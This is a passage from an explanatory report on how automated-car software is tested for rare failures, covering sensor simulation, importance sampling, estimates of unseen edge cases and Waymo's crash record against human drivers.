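In the concrete scenario above, the automated car is closing at 5.6 metres a second with 10 metres to spare. It can match the trailer's speed in time by braking gently, at about 1.5 metres per second squared, so the scenario passes. But if the real detector finds the towing car with a score of 0.99 and misses the trailer, an empty flatbed that hardly rises above the road, the planner calculates with a gap of 18 metres instead of 10. The car then brakes at about 0.9 metres per second squared, just hard enough for 18 metres, and hits the back of the trailer at a closing speed of 13 km/h.

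A real planner would normally leave more room, so this cut-in might end without a collision. But missing the trailer takes eight metres off whatever margin the planner leaves, and a test that gives the planner a perfect object list doesn't reveal this. Testers can then wrongly place a hazardous scenario in ISO 21448's area of known, non-hazardous scenarios.

### Rendered sensors, replayed logs and injected errors

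One remedy is to simulate the sensors as well. The simulator renders camera images and laser returns, and the complete software, including the detector, runs on them. Engineers can then vary the trailer's colour and load, or move the sun. The reliability of the results depends on how closely the rendered data match real data. Looking realistic to a person isn't enough, since a network may respond to textures that people ignore.

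To check the match, engineers can rebuild recorded scenes in the simulator, run the same detector on both versions, and compare the results object by object. Comparing average scores is not enough, because equal scores can hide different errors. Suppose the detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real images and 950 in the rendered ones. The simulation reproduces the detector's failures only if the 50 missed pedestrians are the same in both. If they are all different, the two versions disagree about 100 pedestrians, and the simulation has predicted none of the real misses. Engineers can make this object-by-object comparison only for scenes they have recorded, which excludes most corner cases.

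The EU rules require manufacturers to show that simulated results correlate with physical tests and that the simulation is valid for the scenario concerned. An amendment to the UN rules proposed in June 2026 would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For the trailer, a manufacturer might record that it has compared the tool with real images of box trailers but not of flatbeds.

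Replaying logs avoids the problem of realism because the software runs on recorded sensor data. It works well for finding out when a new detector would have detected an object, but less well once the new software drives differently from the old. If the new version brakes harder by 1 metre per second squared, the car should be half a metre behind its recorded position after one second and 4.5 metres behind after three, yet the images still come from the recorded position. The other vehicles also keep to their recorded paths, so a vehicle following the car may run into it in the replay, even if its driver would have slowed down in reality.

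Uber replayed the Tempe crash with newer software and made a claim about how early that software recognised the woman. The replay can test this claim because it uses data recorded before the newer software could have made the car drive differently. Whether the car would then have stopped in time depends on a model of its braking and on how the woman would have reacted to a car that slowed.

Engineers can also use the simulator that gives the planner a perfect list of objects, but add errors to the list. They measure how often the real detector misses each kind of object at each distance, and how far off its positions are, and then inject errors at the same rates. These tests can run as many times as tests with a perfect list, but the pattern of the errors matters as much as their rate. Suppose the real detector misses the flatbed trailer in 30% of frames. If the simulator drops the trailer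 from each frame independently, the chance that it is missing from a given ten frames in a row is about six in a million, and tracking will bridge most shorter gaps. If the real detector instead misses three trailers in ten throughout their approach, the average rate is the same, but the trailer is missing from the planner's list in 30 of every 100 cut-ins.

The rates are also hard to measure for rare objects. If engineers have clips of 20 flatbeds and the detector misses two, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Engineers can't measure a rate for an object that nobody has recorded.

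The EU's approval tests inject a different kind of error. The authority feeds in the signals that a broken component would produce and checks how the system responds. A detector that confidently misses a trailer isn't broken in this sense and sends no fault signal. The rules rely on other provisions for such errors, such as a check of scenarios with objects that are difficult to detect. On a test track, soft dummies may replace real vehicles if they have the characteristics that matter to the sensors. A dummy car would show whether the system finds cars, but testing whether it finds the flatbed would require a separate dummy.

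### Accelerated testing

Even a realistic simulation needs many trials if failures are rare. In n trials with a failure probability of p, the expected number of failures is np, with a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error of the estimated failure rate is therefore about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. If a failure happens once in a million trials, that requires about 100 million trials.

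The EU rules suggest one fatality in 10 million hours of operation as an indicative safety target for a new system. Estimating a rate that low to within 10% would take a billion hours of driving. A thousand cars driving 20 hours a day would need about 137 years, and developers would probably change the software during that time.

Importance sampling gets around this by making dangerous events more common in the test and correcting for it afterwards. If p(x) is the natural probability of scenario x and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

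estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over all failures of p(x) / q(x)

Suppose that a close cut-in by a towing car happens on one motorway trip in 10,000 and the software fails in one close cut-in out of 100. The natural failure rate is one in a million trips. If every test trip includes a close cut-in, the software fails on one test trip in 100, and each failure has a weight of 1/10,000.

| Trials | Failure rate in the test | Weight of each failure | Trials for 10% relative error |
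|---|---|---|---|
| Natural traffic | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 million |
| A close cut-in on every trip | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

In the bottom row, 10,000 trials produce about 100 failures. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct estimate of one in a million.

The method needs a definition of failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that nobody can formally verify that a car drives correctly, because correct driving has too many exceptions. For example, a car might run a red light at an empty intersection to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. The paper instead uses a continuous measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision during a trial, and estimates the probability that this measure falls below a threshold in normal traffic. Near misses also provide information when the measure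 is continuous.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, a preprint whose journal version appeared in 2024, attribute the long-tail problem to the rarity of safety-critical events and the high dimensionality of driving environments. They see the same difficulty in diagnosing rare diseases. Rarity and high dimensionality make each other worse. The trailer scenario has six parameters, and ten values for each give a million combinations. A street with ten road users could easily have 60 parameters, which at ten values each would give 10⁶⁰ combinations, so a tester can't test them all and has to know which ones to try.

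In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues described a way to search for rare critical cases. They trained simulated drivers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and kept only the critical moments in the training data. The simulated drivers then behaved normally most of the time but endangered the car being tested at well-chosen moments. Feng and colleagues reported that this sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual vehicles. Because the car's cameras could not see those vehicles, the result applies to testing decisions in traffic, not detection.

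Importance sampling is harder to apply to perception. Engineers can measure how often particular gaps and speeds occur, but nobody knows how often an empty flatbed appears in low sun on wet asphalt. If their estimate of p(x) for that scenario is ten times too low, its contribution to the estimated failure rate will be ten times too low as well.

### What the test never draws

The table above assumed that every failure had the same weight. Suppose instead that close cut-ins account for only half of the true failure rate, and that the other half comes from flatbeds in low sun, which the test includes only at their natural frequency. In 10,000 trials, the chance of drawing even one flatbed failure is 0.5%. The estimate will almost always be about half the true rate, with a narrow margin of error that does not account for the missing half. If a flatbed failure does occur, its weight of about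 1 raises the estimate to roughly 100 times the true rate.

If the test gives a scenario a probability of zero, the result is worse, because no number of trials will include it. The formula is correct only if q(x) is above zero wherever the software can fail. In the logical scenario above, a trailer can be up to 2.55 metres wide, so a mobile home 4 metres wide never appears, and neither does an object missing from the simulator's library. An estimate of one failure in a million trips would then leave out any failures involving such mobile homes.

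### Hard for people, hard for networks

Schmidt and colleagues object that the examples in corner-case taxonomies reflect what people find difficult, and the same objection applies to scenario lists. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car is dangerous because there is little time to react, but may resemble thousands of examples in a network's training data, so the scenario reveals little about what that data lacks.

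The EU's cut-in criterion fits this description. Its parameters are closing speed, braking strength and delay, so it tests physics and planning. An expert listing scenarios would have little reason to include a bright yellow raincoat, because human drivers have no difficulty with one, yet Koopman's team found a system that had trouble with it.

Such lists are still useful, because a car has to cope with close cut-ins and hidden pedestrians, but passing the listed scenarios is weak evidence that it won't make confident errors. Scenarios that are hard for a particular network have to come from that network's own failures, which can show up in fleet data as sensor disagreements or changing labels. Engineers can then turn a failure into a logical scenario whose parameters include colour, load, background and light.

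Engineers can also have software search a simulator for combinations of objects and conditions that make the detector fail. The search would turn up some objects that no expert would have listed, and others that cause errors only because of a flaw in the rendered image. To tell them apart, engineers need real pictures of the same thing. If the detector fails on a simulated flatbed at sunset, for example, they may have to photograph a real one on a test track at that time of day.

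## Can the rare cases be listed in advance?

Scenario tests cover only what somebody has recorded, imagined or found by searching, so their value depends on how many cases they miss. Koopman expects them always to miss many, because there are "for practical purposes, an infinite number of edge cases". Some involve strange objects, but many involve ordinary things whose meaning depends on the place and time. His examples include chairs that residents put in the street to reserve a parking space, students dashing across a busy road from the bus just before class, and the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green. The world also keeps changing, so even a complete list would become out of date.

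Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua agree that the tail of rare scenarios is enormous. They compare it to hay, rather than a needle, hidden in a larger haystack, because it contains so many scenarios. But they call it "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", such as Meteor, the Mobileye agent that proposes names for the driving model's weaknesses.

Neither side thinks driving more miles will eventually capture every rare case. They disagree about whether people or software can list enough kinds of rare case that the rest don't matter. Part of that question is statistical, because there is a way to estimate how much is missing from a record.

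### Estimating what nobody has seen

The missing mass is the probability that the next event is of a kind not yet seen. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate it while breaking codes in the Second World War. Suppose a fleet has recorded n surprises, and that a surprise is of kind i with probability pᵢ. The chance that kind i has never appeared is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and a kind that has never appeared adds pᵢ to the missing mass. On average, then,

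missing mass = sum over all kinds of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Nobody can calculate this directly, because nobody knows the probabilities of unseen kinds. However, the chance that kind i has appeared exactly once is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds that the fleet has met exactly once, N₁. Dividing by n gives

N₁ / n = sum over all kinds of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term, which is almost 1 for any rare kind. The missing mass is therefore about N₁/n, the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

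For example, suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and meets 5,000 surprises of 1,250 kinds, and 1,000 of those kinds have come up only once. The missing mass is 1,000/5,000, or 20%. The fleet meets a surprise every 2,000 miles, and one in five is new, so a new kind should turn up about every 10,000 miles.

The estimate counts only the surprises that somebody noticed, so it misses confident perception errors that nobody found. It also assumes that the next miles will resemble the past ones, which fails when a company enters a new city or when a new kind of object, such as the rental scooter, appears on the streets. And it weights each kind of surprise by how often it occurs, regardless of how much harm it does.

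### Light and heavy tails

How fast the missing mass shrinks depends on how the frequencies of the rarer kinds fall off. If the tail is light, for example if each kind is 0.1% less common than the one before it, driving ten times as many miles cuts the missing mass to about a tenth.

Mobileye's model of learning instead assumes a power law, in which the kind at rank i has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), with β = 1.25. After T miles, a fleet has met most kinds down to a rank of about T^(1/β). The combined share of everything rarer is proportional to that rank to the power of 1 − β, so

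missing mass ∝ T^(−(β − 1)/β) = T^(−0.2)

The same exponent appeared earlier for learning limited by rarity alone. Cutting the missing mass tenfold takes 100,000 (10⁵) times as many miles. In the table, both kinds of tail start from the example's 20%.

| Miles driven | Missing mass, light tail | Missing mass, power law with β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20% | 20% |
| 100 million | 2% | 13% |
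| 1 billion | 0.2% | 8% |
| 10 billion | 0.02% | 5% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0002% | 2% |

Drivers in the United States cover about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the bottom row equals nearly four months of the country's driving.

The value 1.25 is not a measurement of driving, but a company could check the shape of its own tail by tracking the share of kinds its fleet has met exactly once. Under a power law, the number of kinds met grows as T^(1/β), and about 1/β of them will have come up exactly once. In the example, that share is 1,000 out of 1,250, or 0.8, which fits β = 1.25, and it would stay near 0.8 as the fleet drove more miles. With the light tail, the fleet would have met about 2,200 kinds by 10 million miles, 45% of them exactly once, and that share would have dropped to 22% by 100 million miles.

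Neither Koopman's essay nor Mobileye's gives such counts. If Mobileye published the share of Meteor's scenarios that had appeared only once, and how that share had changed over time, outsiders would have some evidence on whether the list is nearing completion. Even then, the counts would cover only the rare cases that the fleet had encountered.

### Koopman's ceiling

Koopman (2018) used two invented cases in a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, to explain why testing and fixing can stop working. In both, the car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and the developer tests it for a billion miles.

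| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that turn up | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind found | No surprises left | 1.01 million |

In the example on the right, the developer finds and fixes a thousand faults and the car is 1% better. Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling. The example also assumes that one encounter is enough to fix a fault, which he now doubts.

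The number of miles per surprise is the same in both cases, so a developer could not use it to tell them apart, but the Good–Turing estimate does differ. On the left, almost no kind has come up only once, so the missing mass is close to zero. On the right, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises were the only one of their kind, so the missing mass is about 99%. Real roads presumably have both fairly common surprises that testing removes and a large remainder that it hardly reduces.

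Koopman's summary of his position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), proposes two ways forward. Developers can generalise from what they have recorded to whole classes of unusual situation, which is close to what Mobileye says Meteor does. Cars also need to detect when they have met something unexpected, so they can stay safe without knowing what it is. Uncertainty estimates perform poorly on unknown objects, which shows how hard this detection is.

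### Ordinary things in new combinations

A list of objects would still leave out combinations. Suppose that there are 100 ordinary things a street scene can contain, such as a person, a pole, a stop sign, a dog or a ladder. Each appears in one scene in 100, independently of the others, and a company records a million scenes.

| Things appearing together | Possible combinations | Average sightings of each | Share never recorded |
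|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 10,000 | None |
| Two | 4,950 | 100 | Almost none |
| Three | 161,700 | 1 | 37% |
| Four | 3,921,225 | 0.01 | 99% |

The company has thousands of images of each thing on the list but no images of more than a third of the combinations of three. The table also ignores how the things relate to each other, so a person holding a pole with a stop sign on it and a person leaning on such a pole count as the same combination.

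Objects on real streets cluster, so road workers and cones appear together far more often than this model predicts, and other combinations are even rarer than it predicts. Most combinations also need no special response. A person, a pole and a ladder together usually call for nothing beyond what each calls for alone, and a network that has learned to handle each may handle all three together. But if just one combination in 1,000 changes what the car should do, about 160 sets of three and 3,900 sets of four matter, and the million scenes would lack about 60 of those sets of three and nearly all of those sets of four.

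Koopman gives several examples that do change the right response. A stop paddle held out by a crossing guard means that cars should stay stopped, while the same paddle hanging at the guard's side means nothing. A student at a street corner may have a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, standing on its hind legs. He slowed down because it looked odd, then realized that the dog was straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, and possibly its owner.

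A perfect detector would have labelled the person and the dog correctly, with high confidence scores. Koopman didn't have the situation on a list either, but he reacted to something that seemed out of place and gave himself more time. This suggests that general caution can replace some of the list, provided the car can recognise that something is odd.

### What a name covers

Mobileye's argument relies on one name being able to cover many situations. If engineers define a class called "unusual trailer", they can search for boat trailers, mobile homes and loading ramps without listing each one. People and language models can also name cases, such as an aeroplane on a road, even if no car in the fleet has filmed them.

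There is some evidence that a list can work even if it leaves out the object the car later meets. Ilyas and colleagues trained a detector on generated objects, and it did only slightly worse when they left out the objects that appeared in its test sets. A detector that only has to flag solid things on the road may therefore not need a complete list.

A name is less useful when the failure depends on something the name doesn't mention. Suppose engineers collect 200 clips of unusual trailers, and the network misses the trailer in all four clips of low, empty flatbeds but in only two of the other 196. The 3% failure rate for the class might look acceptable, and it wouldn't reveal the problem with flatbeds. The engineers could name flatbeds separately, but the network might miss them only against dark asphalt, or only when the towing vehicle is a van. The number of possible splits grows in the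 same way as the combinations in the table. Mobileye's gallery of tail scenarios includes double parking "in all its inventive forms", which is one name for many forms that nobody has listed.

The choice of names also changes the statistics. In the 10-million-mile example, suppose 150 of the 1,000 kinds seen once are different odd trailers. If the company merges them into a single class, the number of kinds seen once drops to 850 and the estimated missing mass falls from 20% to 17%, although the software is no better at detecting trailers. A scenario database can look nearly complete for the same reason. If it has a class called "vehicle changes lane", hardly any lane change will count as new, however strange the vehicle. A claim that a database is 99% complete therefore means little without the rule for deciding when two situations are the same.

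A stricter rule would count two situations as the same kind only if fixing the software for one also fixes it for the other. Checking this takes a lot of work, and the answer differs from network to network. Mobileye's looser rule counts only the errors that Meteor can label, so the tail can be listed partly by definition.

Koopman and Mobileye can therefore both be right. The number of useful names for rare cases may be manageable, but the number of ways to fail within each one is not. The number of ways to fail matters more for safety, and the evidence so far favours Koopman on it. Nobody has published a count showing that new failures are becoming rarer.

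### Proving safety without a list

A developer might not need the list. Car makers never listed every situation in which human drivers crash, but the crashes can still be counted. If a driverless fleet crashes less often per mile than human drivers do, it is safer than they are, whatever the unlisted cases are. Koopman says the question has always been whether companies can catch enough cases that people will accept the remaining risk, not whether they can catch every one.

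Showing that a serious event is rare takes many miles of driving. If the event happens at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles with no event, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car was at least as safe would take 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than 12 years. One death during the test would have raised the requirement to about 435 million miles. In his 2018 slides, Koopman uses a similar rule, testing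 for three to ten times the expected interval between mishaps. For one critical mishap per 100 million miles, he recommends a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

### What the crash record shows

Automated fleets can now cover distances like these. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five American metropolitan areas. That is close to RAND's figure of 275 million, but it doesn't settle the question RAND asked. RAND's calculation requires miles without any deaths and assumes a single unchanging system, while Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

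Less severe crashes happen often enough to compare. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. The table shows injury crashes of four types over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
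|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

The bottom row is relevant to missed objects because hitting something solid in the road is often a single-vehicle crash. Its number would probably be higher if Waymo's cars regularly failed to detect such objects on city streets.

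Waymo publishes these totals itself, using a method from peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, both by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. In the earlier paper, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. The later paper covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

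The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports to the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). In Austin the rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but that rate is based on only two crashes.

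For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment and use the whole urban area. With their benchmark, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is about 76% instead of 90%. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that dividing crashes by miles doesn't make a comparison valid, because the result still depends on the benchmark, the geography and the driving conditions. Waymo's injury crash rate is well below both benchmarks, so the finding that it has fewer such crashes looks solid, but the size of the reduction looks less certain.

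Another objection, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage insurance claims and 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance. The reductions against all human-driven cars were only about two percentage points larger, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

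Waymo's figures also exclude freeways and come from cities with hardly any snow. Nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so there were fewer people to injure, though Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments doesn't depend on passengers. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car "safe", as Teoh and colleagues put it. The results apply only to Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates.

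### Safe on average, wrong every time

A self-driving fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail at the same rare case again and again. If a situation came up once in a million miles and the car handled it wrongly every time, there would be about 271 failures in Waymo's 271 million miles. If one failure in 20 injured somebody, there would be about 14 extra injury crashes. Adding these to Waymo's actual record would raise its injury crash rate from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, which is still 81% below the human benchmark.

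Failures that hurt nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child, don't appear in the crash rate. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026, and those incidents would not count either, because there were no collisions and the comparison excludes freeways.

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving, because its crash rate would otherwise be higher. This is a good argument for situations that its fleet meets regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or another driver running a red light, but a much weaker one for a situation that the fleet has met five times. Infobae also reports Koopman's complaint that overall safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down corner cases and minor incidents.

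Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua agree with Koopman on this point. They call a long average time between failures necessary but not sufficient, and their example of the fallen motorcycle rider shows why. Koopman adds that a dangerous failure that harms nobody is still a safety problem, because as fleets grow, such failures will eventually harm someone. Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a week, so they meet a once-in-a-million-miles situation several times a week.

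Counting crashes on the road also takes too long to show that the car handles any one rare case safely. By the rule of three, showing that the car fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters requires 300 encounters without a failure. At one encounter per million miles, that is 300 million miles, more than Waymo has ever driven. A simulator or test track can provide 300 encounters in days, but only for cases someone has already listed.
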